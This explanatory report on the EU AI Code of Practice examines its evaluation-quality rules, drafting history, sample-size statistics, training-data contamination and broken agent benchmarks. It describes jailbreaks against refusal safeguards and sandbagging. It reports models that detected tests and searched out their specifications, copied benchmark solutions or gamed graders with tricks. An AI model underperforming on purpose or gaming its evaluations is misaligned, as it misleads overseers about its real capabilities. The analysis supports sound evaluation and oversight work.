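# Evaluation quality criteria in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

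## What the Code of Practice is and what it says about testing models

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to help these companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every developer of these models. The Safety and Security chapter, which this report calls "the Code", applies only to the few companies with the most capable models.

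Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code sets out ten commitments, from identifying risks to reporting serious incidents. Several of them depend on model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do or causes. A company decides whether to release a model partly based on these tests, so a weak test can lead it to release a dangerous model. The Code therefore also sets standards for the tests, most of them in a short annex, Appendix 3.

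### The duty in the AI Act

The legal duty behind the Code is Article 55 of the AI Act (full text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page), which has applied since 2 August 2025. Under paragraph 1(a), providers (companies that place a model on the EU market) must evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The rest of paragraph 1 requires them to assess and reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. According to the Act's preamble, providers should evaluate a model particularly before it first goes on the market (reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* page).

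Article 55 applies only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). In a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the Code said they wrote it assuming that about 5 to 15 providers would be covered.

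The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on grounds other than compute, and it has said that a model's autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive. The amended Act, in the version that the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) marked up, covers companies based outside the EU as soon as they place a model on the EU market.

### What signing the Code does

Signing the Code is voluntary. Article 55(2) of the AI Act gives providers three ways to show compliance. The legally strongest is to meet a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that meets one has a presumption of conformity, which means regulators start by assuming that it has met the legal duties the standard covers. Until a standard exists, providers may rely on a code of practice. Providers that use neither must demonstrate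 "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

Following a code of practice does not create a presumption of conformity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, describes codes as having "limited legal effect" for this reason. The Code's objectives already stated that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could therefore in principle find that a signatory had followed every measure and still breached Article 55.

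Signatories mostly get a simpler relationship with the regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the commitments they signed. A company outside the Code must report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. The Code therefore has some influence even over companies that reject it. These companies may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. The difference matters more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers to investigate and enforce took effect, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

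Signatories can leave at any time, and they can opt out of single chapters. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It also listed xAI as having signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list does not show whether each of the 21 signed all three chapters. Several are small firms that may never build a model with systemic risk, and the Safety and Security chapter is optional for them.

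Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed the Code. In July 2025 its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, announced that it would not sign (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*), complaining that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers. The large Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, have not signed either. Under Article 55, a company that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market must evaluate that model whether or not it has signed the Code.

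### The risks and the kinds of test

Signatories must look for systemic risks of several types, including risks to public health and to fundamental rights. Four risks are compulsory for every model that the Code covers:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk: the model could help someone cause an attack or accident with such materials, for example by making a weapon easier for a beginner to produce.
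- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model could enable large, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

For each risk, Measure 3.2 of the Code requires evaluations of the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects. Capabilities are what it can do and propensities are what it tends to do. Affordances are what its surroundings make possible, such as the tools it can reach. The measure lists eight methods as examples, without saying what any of them looks like in practice. Five are common enough to need explaining:

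- A question set tests knowledge. Testers might put several hundred questions to a model about why a virus culture has failed, and count the right answers.
- A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks with common scoring rules, so that people can compare models. Forty hacking exercises that many laboratories run in the same way would be one.
- In a task-based test the model has to do the work and not just answer questions about it. A tester might give it a command line and a practice network with a planted weakness, then see whether it breaks in.
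- In red-teaming the testers act as attackers. They might spend a week trying to talk a model out of its refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent.
- A human uplift study measures how much a model helps people. One group of novices might plan a laboratory procedure with the model and another with only a search engine, after which experts grade both sets of plans.

These methods overlap, since a benchmark may consist of questions or of tasks. The remaining methods on the list are simulations, model organisms (models that researchers train to have a bad trait so they can study it) and proxy evaluations, which replace tests that would need classified material. Signatories may choose among the methods, as long as their choice suits the model and the risk. But every signatory must include some open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model without a fixed script and look for behaviour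 that nobody predicted.

### One model's path to release

Suppose a provider is training a successor to its best model. It already has a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document in which every signatory describes how it manages systemic risk. The Framework divides each of the four compulsory risks into tiers. For cyber offence, a model might enter one tier when it can find known flaws in a small company's network and the next when it can break into a well-defended network without human help. The Code requires the tiers to be measurable and to refer to capabilities, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached.

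During training, the provider runs what the Code calls lighter-touch evaluations, many of which will be automated. The Framework sets the trigger points for them, such as each doubling of training compute or just before employees get access. If a quick hacking test shows a jump in ability, the provider must examine the model more broadly or deeply, or start the full assessment early.

Lighter-touch evaluations do not have to meet Appendix 3. This is reasonable, since a provider may test dozens of unfinished versions and could hardly run a human uplift study on each. But if a crude test misses a jump in ability, the provider has no reason to look harder and may not discover the error until the full assessment. By then, the company's own staff may have been using the model for months.

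The provider must carry out the full assessment before the model goes on the market, and Appendix 3 applies to this assessment. The provider identifies the systemic risks and then analyses each one. As part of this analysis, it runs evaluations, gathers evidence that does not depend on the model, such as incident records and expert interviews, works out how harm could come about, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. It need not repeat earlier work that is still appropriate.

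The provider then compares its findings with its tiers and adds a safety margin, which must allow for, among other things, the chance that the tests did not reveal everything the model can do. It may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable against criteria it wrote itself. Otherwise, it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The AI Office does not approve releases at any stage.

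Providers must send the AI Office a Model Report, which covers the model's risks, tests and safeguards, by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must give the reasons for going ahead and any new information that materially changes the wider risk picture, but it can leave out the detailed evaluation results. The public can therefore be using a model for about three weeks before the AI Office sees how the provider tested it.

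After release, the provider must monitor the model in use. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office told signatories at a July 2026 meeting how analysing real-world usage can complement pre-release tests. The provider must repeat the full assessment if something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. New tools for the model, a serious incident or a marked improvement in evaluation methods could do so. The provider must also update the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

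### The standard in Appendix 3

The Code's general term for a good evaluation is "high scientific and technical rigour", which requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity if its result is accurate in the test setting and free of methodological faults. It has external validity if the result is a sound guide to how the model behaves outside the test. It is reproducible if other people get consistent results using the same data, code, methods and conditions. A hacking test could be flawlessly executed and repeatable but still lack external validity because its practice network is unlike any that an attacker would meet.

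The remaining parts of Appendix 3 cover how testers work and who they are. Appendix 3.3 concerns the safeguards around a model more than the model itself. Suppose a provider concedes that its model has enough knowledge to help with a biological weapon, but argues that release is acceptable because the model refuses such requests. The provider must then test those refusals in proportion to how much its argument relies on them. Its testers must attack them, for example with jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its rules) or by retraining the model to comply. The Code also requires them to consider whether anyone has already got around the safeguards and how likely the safeguards are to weaken later. A provider whose model lacks the dangerous knowledge altogether could do much less of this testing.

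| Part of Appendix 3 | Subject | Question about an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Rigour | Is the result accurate within the test, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible? |
| 3.2 | Elicitation | Did the testers bring out the full range of what the model can do, including anything it might hide? |
| 3.3 | Safeguards | Do the safeguards work, and do they hold when someone attacks them? |
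| 3.4 | Teams and resources | Did the testers have enough expertise, access, information, time and computing power? |
| 3.5 | Independent external evaluation | Did qualified outsiders test the model too and, if not, does an exception apply? |

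## Why the Code sets quality criteria and names no tests

The Code regulates only how well a provider tests its AI models. It prescribes no benchmark, procedure or pass mark, so two companies can measure the same risk with entirely different tests and both comply. EU law on car emissions, by contrast, specifies the driving cycle that a car must complete in a laboratory and how much of each pollutant it may emit.

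The Code sets quality criteria for evaluations but names no tests, which is a slightly surprising way to implement a law that calls for "standardised protocols and tools". The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting arrived at this approach over four versions in eight months. Their drafts also left the choice of tests to providers, but differed in how precisely they defined a good test.

### Four versions of the wording

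The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, set short, ambitious requirements for evaluations. Providers would run "best-in-class evaluations" with "high scientific rigour" and enough elicitation to "fully elicit the capabilities of a model". Elicitation means technical work such as giving the model tools or retraining it. The draft did not define the quoted phrases, and the chairs asked readers, in boxes beside the text, what the "gold standard" for rigour was and how to tell "whether an evaluation was thorough enough". The draft already listed seven of the Code's eight example methods, all except task-based tests.

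Readers asked for definitions, and the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) supplied them in December. Rigour now meant internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. An evaluation was portable if other researchers could easily run it themselves. The draft listed evidence for each property, such as large enough samples and proof that test material had not leaked into the training data. It defined state-of-the-art methods as those that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators. It also excluded saturated benchmarks, on which models score too high for the results to tell them apart, and any method the AI Office listed as insufficiently rigorous.

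The elicitation measure grew in the same way. Providers would have to match both the best-known combination of techniques for their model or a comparable one and what realistic misusers could achieve. They would also have to guard against sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms. For the most severe risks, they would put roughly as much effort into elicitation as into their leading non-safety research projects.

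The December draft also attached numerical targets, called key performance indicators, to many of its measures. The chairs described them as preliminary. These were the main ones for the quality of evaluations:

| What the indicator counted | Target |
|---|---|
| Evaluations for the highest risk tier that were state of the art | 80% |
| Evaluations for lower tiers that were state of the art | 50% |
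| Evaluations with high internal and external validity | 75% |
| Evaluations for the highest tier that someone had reproduced | 50% |
| Fully portable evaluations (larger companies only) | 25% |
| Evaluations with reported uncertainty | 100% |
| Engineering hours on elicitation for the highest tier, compared with the largest non-safety project | 75% |
| The same comparison for lower tiers | 33% |

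Some of the draft's targets would have been easy to check. A regulator can see whether a company reported the uncertainty in its results, or whether anyone reproduced them. Others still depended on difficult judgments. To report that 75% of its evaluations had high validity, a company would first have to decide which ones did. It could then raise the percentage by adding easy, well-understood tests. The target for engineering hours was ambiguous. If a company's largest project took 100,000 hours, the draft could have meant 75,000 hours of elicitation in total or an average of 75,000 per evaluation.

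The chairs had removed the indicators by March 2025. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wrote that they had "instead sharpened the reporting Commitments" and that readers should not expect indicators in the final version. The draft still called for "state-of-the-art model evaluations". techUK (2025), a British industry association, described the removal as a major change.

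The final Code of July 2025 kept internal validity, external validity and reproducibility but dropped portability. It also kept the duties to minimise under-elicitation and sandbagging, but set no target for hours. The December draft had let providers depart from full rigour in exploratory work if they documented it, whereas the final Code exempts lighter-touch evaluations from Appendix 3 altogether.

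The wording did not soften everywhere. According to the recitals of the final *Safety and Security Chapter*, appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art". The recitals allow a less advanced method only if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

### What companies, critics and the chairs said

Microsoft objected most specifically to the hours target. Its German subsidiary filed two papers on the drafts in the German parliament's lobby register. The Lobbyregister's entry on the *KI Verordnung* (2025) shows that the company sent them to the economics ministry in February and April 2025. In the first, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft argued that a fixed percentage of engineering hours would lock in current methods and discourage automation. This is a fair point, because a company that automated its red-teaming might test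 more thoroughly in fewer hours and so miss the target. Microsoft asked for "outcome-oriented" measures that would let providers choose their own methods.

A group of model providers warned more broadly, in a joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, that many measures and indicators "risk restricting the development of emerging best practices". The paper shares whole sentences with Microsoft's, so it should not count as a fully independent opinion.

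Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, judged in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that big companies could mostly meet even the draft's most intensive requirements. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, thought the draft too permissive. It counted 30 uses of phrases like "are encouraged" and asked for firm requirements and independent evaluation protocols.

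Criticism from civil society grew sharper after the third draft. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, said that the drafters had considerably diluted the safeguards since the first draft. Writing for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, Küsters warned in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the result might merely legitimise what companies already did. Microsoft still found the draft too prescriptive. Its second paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, objected to detailed credentials for evaluators, such as a PhD, and to compulsory outside assessment, and argued that "AI evaluation science and standards are nascent".

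The chairs had their own reason to remove the indicators, though industry pressure may well have contributed. Since November, their drafting principles had included avoiding "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics", and engineering hours are plainly a proxy for good elicitation. When they released the third draft, the chairs stressed the need to balance clear commitments with the flexibility to adapt, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

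The chairs did not think the finished text could work alone. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they called it the best framework of its kind in the world, but said it had required "difficult trade-offs". They asked the Commission for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and for continuing AI Office guidance on how to comply. They also wanted the AI Office to expand its safety unit to 100 staff and create a separate team to follow frontier AI developments, a job nobody there had. These requests matter more because the Code names no tests, so a regulator enforcing its quality criteria has to know what a good test currently looks like.

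### Reasons to leave tests out

Benchmarks quickly become outdated. The December draft would have required providers to review their evaluations at least every six months and retire those that no longer worked. The Code cannot be updated that often. Even the chairs proposed reviewing it only about every two years, and according to the third draft's preamble, signatories would have to sign any update. If the Code had named a benchmark in July 2025, that benchmark could have been useless for much of the time providers were required to use it.

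This is a good reason to keep tests out of the Code's text, but a weaker reason to have no official tests at all, because the AI Office could name them in guidance and revise the list every few months. The December draft's proposed list of inadequate methods would have worked similarly.

The right test also depends on the risk and the model. A study of whether novices can plan a laboratory procedure shows nothing about hacking. A company that lets anyone download its model must consider what strangers could do by retraining it, which is less of a concern for a company that keeps the model on its own servers. But the four compulsory risks are the same for every signatory, so the EU could require one common test for each and let companies add their own. This would probably work best for cyber offence, where a computer can often score the result. It would work worst for harmful manipulation,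 which Microsoft considered especially difficult to measure in a model outside the product that uses it.

Companies can also train for a test they know in advance. Volkswagen did something similar when it installed software that recognised the laboratory test and reduced emissions only during it. In tests of dangerous capabilities, a company likewise benefits from a low score. Leaked answers would raise the score, so the greater worry is that the company would train the model to refuse or fail those exercises. In tests of safeguards, it could train the model to resist the attacks on the official list and leave it open to others.

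Secret tests would solve much of this problem, but someone has to write them, guard them and replace them when they leak or become too easy. The AI Office would have to hire more technical experts to do this, and the chairs already thought it had too few.

### Reasons to name them

The most common complaint about the Code's approach is vagueness. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, welcomed in one statement the drafters' decision to focus on results and not prescribe methods. On the day the Commission published the Code, however, Bitkom (2025) complained of very extensive but vaguely worded duties to test and check. Companies can hardly have both complete freedom of method and complete certainty about what the regulator will accept. Several of the December indicators set precise targets for things that nobody could count precisely, which is some defence of the final text.

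A more serious problem is that providers largely judge themselves, using tests they chose and risk tiers they wrote. Küsters's warning about legitimising existing practice applies here, because a company can usually find some respectable method that its model passes. To guard against this, the Code normally requires outsiders to test the model too, and the AI Office reads the Model Report and can challenge it. But this works only if the AI Office can recognise a poor test. If a benchmark were compulsory, the AI Office would mainly have to check that the company ran it properly and reported the right score.

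Letting providers choose their own tests also makes results hard to compare. The first draft would have required providers to share results in a "transparent and easily comparable format". The December measures on collecting evidence no longer included this requirement. Portability, which would have made it easier to run one provider's test on another's model, was gone by July. A provider can decide whether its own model is safe to release without ranking it against others, but a regulator has more use for a ranking because it must decide which models to examine first. The regulator could run one set of tests on every model itself, or wait for a European harmonised standard with common protocols.

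### One benchmark under two rules

Suppose an EU rule required every provider to run a particular benchmark of forty hacking exercises, and to add strict safeguards to any model that solved 36 or more. A provider whose new model solved 39 would comply by reporting the score and adding the safeguards. The AI Office could check this quickly, and it could see that a rival's model, which solved 31, did not need the same safeguards.

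The score is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is, though. A model that can barely solve the exercises and a model that could break into a bank might both solve 39 of them. The rival's score may also be misleading if the rival gave its model no tools and only one attempt at each exercise. To prevent this, the EU would have to add rules on elicitation much like those in Appendix 3.

Under the Code, the provider must place the model in one of the provider's own risk tiers. Suppose the next tier starts where a model can break into a well-defended network without human help. A score of 39 out of 40 on a set of exercises cannot show that the model is below that tier. The provider should first check whether the model saw the exercises in training, since it may have memorised the solutions. The provider then needs a harder test, such as a simulated company network with working defences, and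 must give the model the tools and time that a serious attacker would have. The December draft would have made part of this explicit by excluding saturated benchmarks.

A very low score could be more useful. If the forty exercises are easy and a well-equipped model cannot solve any of them, the provider may be able to rule out the risk without building a simulated network. The exception in the Code's recitals seems to fit this case.

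The Code's rule is therefore better at identifying the more dangerous model, provided that the harder test is sound. But the simulated network might contain a defence that hardly any real company uses, and the model might fail only because of it. The provider would then record a failure, keep the model in the lower tier and release it. Its Model Report would describe a demanding test with good tools and many attempts. To find the mistake, the AI Office would need someone who understands network security well enough to ask about that defence.

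## Internal validity, or accuracy within the test

Internal validity is the first part of rigour. Under the glossary that Samwald and colleagues attached to the Code, results must be "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free from methodological shortcomings that could undermine them. A hacking test would fail this standard if the scoring program recorded successful break-ins as failures, or if the model passed only because it had seen the answers.

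The glossary lists ways in which a provider may show internal validity. The main ones are:

- large enough samples, and measures of statistical significance and power
- disclosed test settings and control of confounding variables
- keeping test data out of training
- re-runs under varied conditions
- detailed inspection of what the model did
- unbiased labelling.

The words "may be shown by, e.g." make these examples rather than requirements. Some of them cannot apply to every test. A hacking test scored by a computer, for instance, has no human graders who could be biased. A provider does not break the Code merely by skipping one example. But Appendix 3.1 does require internal validity, and a provider could follow every example and still have an inaccurate test.

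### Sample size and error bars

Suppose a model passes 30 of 100 hacking tasks. Those tasks are a sample of all the similar ones that testers could have written, and another 100 would probably have produced a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the standard formulas for handling this. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, it is:

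SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.3 × 0.7/100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from about 21% to 39%. If testers repeated the test many times with new tasks, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the model's true pass rate.

Without error bars, a provider can mistake a chance difference in scores for a sign that one model is more dangerous than another. If one model passes 30 of 100 tasks and the next passes 36 of 100 similar tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 6.6 points, so the six-point gap could easily be chance.

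To find out whether the gap is real, the provider needs a test with enough statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and aim for 80% power. The number of tasks for each model is then:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/(*p*₂ − *p*₁)² = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2304)/0.06² ≈ 960

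The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The conventional 80% power is questionable for safety tests because it leaves a one in five chance of missing a real increase in a dangerous ability. Raising the power to 95% would take about 1,590 tasks per model.

The same formulas show how little a small test can reveal:

| Tasks per model | 95% interval around a score of 30% | Smallest rise from 30% that the test detects with 80% power | Highest plausible pass rate if the model passes none |
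|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16–44% | 30 points | 9% |
| 100 | 21–39% | 19 points | 4% |
| 400 | 26–34% | 9 points | 1% |
| 1,000 | 27–33% | 6 points | 0.4% |

The last column uses the Wilson interval because the simple standard error is zero when a model fails every task, which would imply complete certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the usual intervals on simulated results with known true answers. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the truth only 92.5% of the time, and they were less reliable on smaller tests. It recommends Bayesian methods or the Wilson interval instead. If a model passes none of *n* tasks, the upper end of the Wilson interval is 1.96²/(*n* + 1.96²), or about 9% for 40 tasks.

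This matters because a low success rate can still be dangerous. A model that succeeds at 5% of hacking tasks would fail every task in a 40-task test about 13% of the time, yet a 5% success rate might be enough for an attacker who could run the model against hundreds of targets.

Expensive tests tend to be small. Bowyer and colleagues note that specialised benchmarks often have only tens to hundreds of examples per task, because experts have to write and check them. MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, has 75. Running the tests costs money too. *GardenBench* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of benchmarking the most advanced models is rising 3- to 18-fold a year. It also cites a bill of $40,000 for running nine models once through nine benchmarks.

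Small samples also affect one of the Code's exemptions. A provider can skip some duties, including outside testing, for a model that it judges "similarly safe or safer" compared with an accepted earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a "negligible margin of error". With 40 tasks, the margin of error is much too large to be negligible, and finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists. The Code requires a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors, but a provider that never calculates the error cannot know how wide the safety margin needs to be.

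Researchers have often neglected these statistics. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review did not cover companies' private tests, which could be better or worse.

The Code does little to correct the habit directly. Measure 7.3 lists what a Model Report must contain. It requires all relevant results and an explanation of how the provider scored them, but does not mention error bars. The December 2024 draft had set a target of reporting uncertainty for every evaluation.

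### Getting more from a small test

A provider needs fewer tasks to tell two models apart if it gives both the same tasks and compares the results task by task. This removes the risk that one model gets an easier set. The more closely the two models' results correlate, the fewer tasks are needed. With a correlation of 0.5, distinguishing a score of 30% from one of 36% would take about 480 tasks instead of 960. Miller calls the gain "free", since the provider usually has both sets of results already.

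Repeated runs help with a different source of error. A model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a single run mixes its ability with luck. If the model attempts each task *K* times and the provider averages the results, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) is:

(variance in difficulty between tasks + average variance between attempts/*K*)/*n*

In Miller's example of two models answering 198 questions, increasing the attempts per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But repetition cannot make up for too few tasks, because *K* divides only the second term. In another of Miller's examples, four attempts per question halve the variance, and unlimited attempts would remove only two-thirds of it. If a provider's 40 tasks happen to be unusually easy, the score will be misleadingly high even if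 the provider runs them a thousand times.

The Code also suggests changing the conditions between runs, for example by using stronger prompts or weaker safeguards. A provider that uses only one prompt may get a consistent score that depends on how that prompt happens to be worded.

All these calculations assume that the tasks are independent. Test writers often produce many variants of one source problem, and a model that fails one variant will probably fail the others. A standard correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tasks from each source and *ρ* measures how similar results from the same source are. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated *ρ* at 0.74 for a set of school mathematics problems. At that value, 100 problems made from 10 templates give about as much information as 13 independent problems.

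Qiu checked the effect by repeatedly drawing sets of 100 problems. Scores typically varied by 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but by 9.2 points when the problems came from only 10 templates. The effect was much weaker for coding tasks from real software projects, where 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. A provider that tests hacking on five practice networks with 20 tasks each should therefore be wary of treating them as 100 independent tasks.

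### Answers in the training data

A model that has seen a test's answers in training can pass by recalling them, a problem known as contamination. As precautions, the Code mentions setting test data aside so that the model never trains on it, and respecting canary strings, which are unique markers that test writers put in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data.

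These precautions often fail. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an unusually direct check on four publicly available base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a question from one of 20 benchmarks, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typing error. A comparable DeepSeek model reproduced 9%.

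When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE fell from first to last of the four. This adjustment is harsh, since the model might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. But the researchers counted only complete, near-exact copies, so they would have missed answers that a model had memorized loosely.

Finished models also show signs of contamination. The same researchers asked the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a task to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. It listed four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden scoring rules. While solving tasks normally, it stated what appeared to be hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

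OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce solutions or exact task details from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 coding tasks.

Leaked answers usually raise a model's score, which in a test of dangerous capabilities merely makes the provider too cautious. But they can also hide an increase in those capabilities if an older model had seen the answers and its successor had not, because the older model's inflated score could make the successor look no more capable.

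Keeping a test set private prevents only some inflated scores, because a model with tools can also find answers during the test, as *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) cites a case in which models on a web-search benchmark began to detect that they were being tested and searched online for the test's specification. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

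A copied solution gets the same score as an original one, so testers have to read the trajectory, the full record of the model's steps and outputs in a test run, to tell them apart. Detailed inspection of trajectories is another of the Code's examples.

### Tests that score the wrong thing

Even with fresh tasks and a large sample, a test can mark answers incorrectly. This is a particular problem for tests of agents (models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks), because a program has to judge whether a complicated job succeeded. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten popular agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. In seven, tasks could be impossible or have shortcuts, so success did not match the ability being tested. Seven had scoring that did not reliably show whether the agent had succeeded. All ten had weaknesses in how they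 reported results.

In the airline section of one customer-service benchmark, 38% of the tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct response was to leave the booking alone. A program that did nothing therefore scored 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. The auditors also found that a benchmark of computer use understated one agent's performance on web-browser tasks by 28 points because the websites had changed since the benchmark's release.

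CVE-Bench, for example, tests whether agents can exploit real weaknesses in websites. In one type of attack, the intruder makes a database pause and learns its contents from the delays. The scoring program only looked for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by including the word anywhere, even if nothing paused. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw inflated the success rate by 32.5 percentage points. None of the statistical checks would have caught it, because a larger sample would have given a more precise estimate of the same inflated rate.

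Overly strict tests may be more dangerous, because they make a capable model look weak. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models had not reliably solved, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that was not in the instructions. Because of how OpenAI chose these tasks, the percentage is a poor estimate for the rest, but the faulty tasks it found made up about 16% of the whole benchmark.

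In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew the advice less than five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken too. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while a separate review with five engineers per task put the number at 249.

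Another audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's figure also includes tasks whose tests accept incomplete solutions, which probably explains part of the difference.

If hacking tasks had faults like these, a provider could release a dangerous model by mistake. Suppose 30% of the tasks reject correct solutions and the provider's next risk tier starts at a score of 75%. A model that solved every task correctly would score 70% and stay in the lower tier.

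An agent may also exploit faults in a test without anyone intending it to. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes an automated audit of ten agent benchmarks. Simple tricks earned near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving the tasks. The audit shows that such cheating is possible but does not measure how often models do it in ordinary runs. Providers still need to check for it, because a high score from cheating is evidence of a different ability from the one they set out to measure.

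### Settings, confounders and labels

A score means little without the settings that produced it, such as the time limit, the tools and the number of attempts. Even a minor setting can affect the score, such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Testers sometimes set it to zero to get steadier results. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, doing so raises the average score from 67% to 75%, although the model knows no more than before. If a provider tests one model at the higher temperature and another at zero without disclosing the difference, the model tested at zero will look more capable.

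A confounding variable is something other than the ability being tested that affects the score. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required answers in a structured format, which can lower the score of a model that knows the answer. Refusal is a common confounder in safety tests. A model that declines to explain how to grow a virus gets the same zero as one that does not know. Appendix 3.4 therefore requires enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the results. A model might also underperform on purpose, which is a problem for elicitation.

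Labelling bias arises when graders have expectations about the answers they grade. In a human uplift study, experts might give higher marks to plans they know came from the group with the AI model. Blinding prevents this by hiding which group wrote each plan. The provider can also have several experts grade the same plans and report how often they agree, since a result that depends on who graded the plans is not very accurate.

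The Bean review is a good example of such reporting. Two experts separately assessed 46 of its papers, and their agreement score was 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This agreement is only moderate, so the review's percentages are less exact than their decimal places suggest.

The problem remains when an AI model replaces human graders. Zhu and colleagues found a benchmark whose AI grader accepted an empty reply as correct on some tasks. They recommend checking a grader's accuracy before relying on it.

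### Does the definition ask too much?

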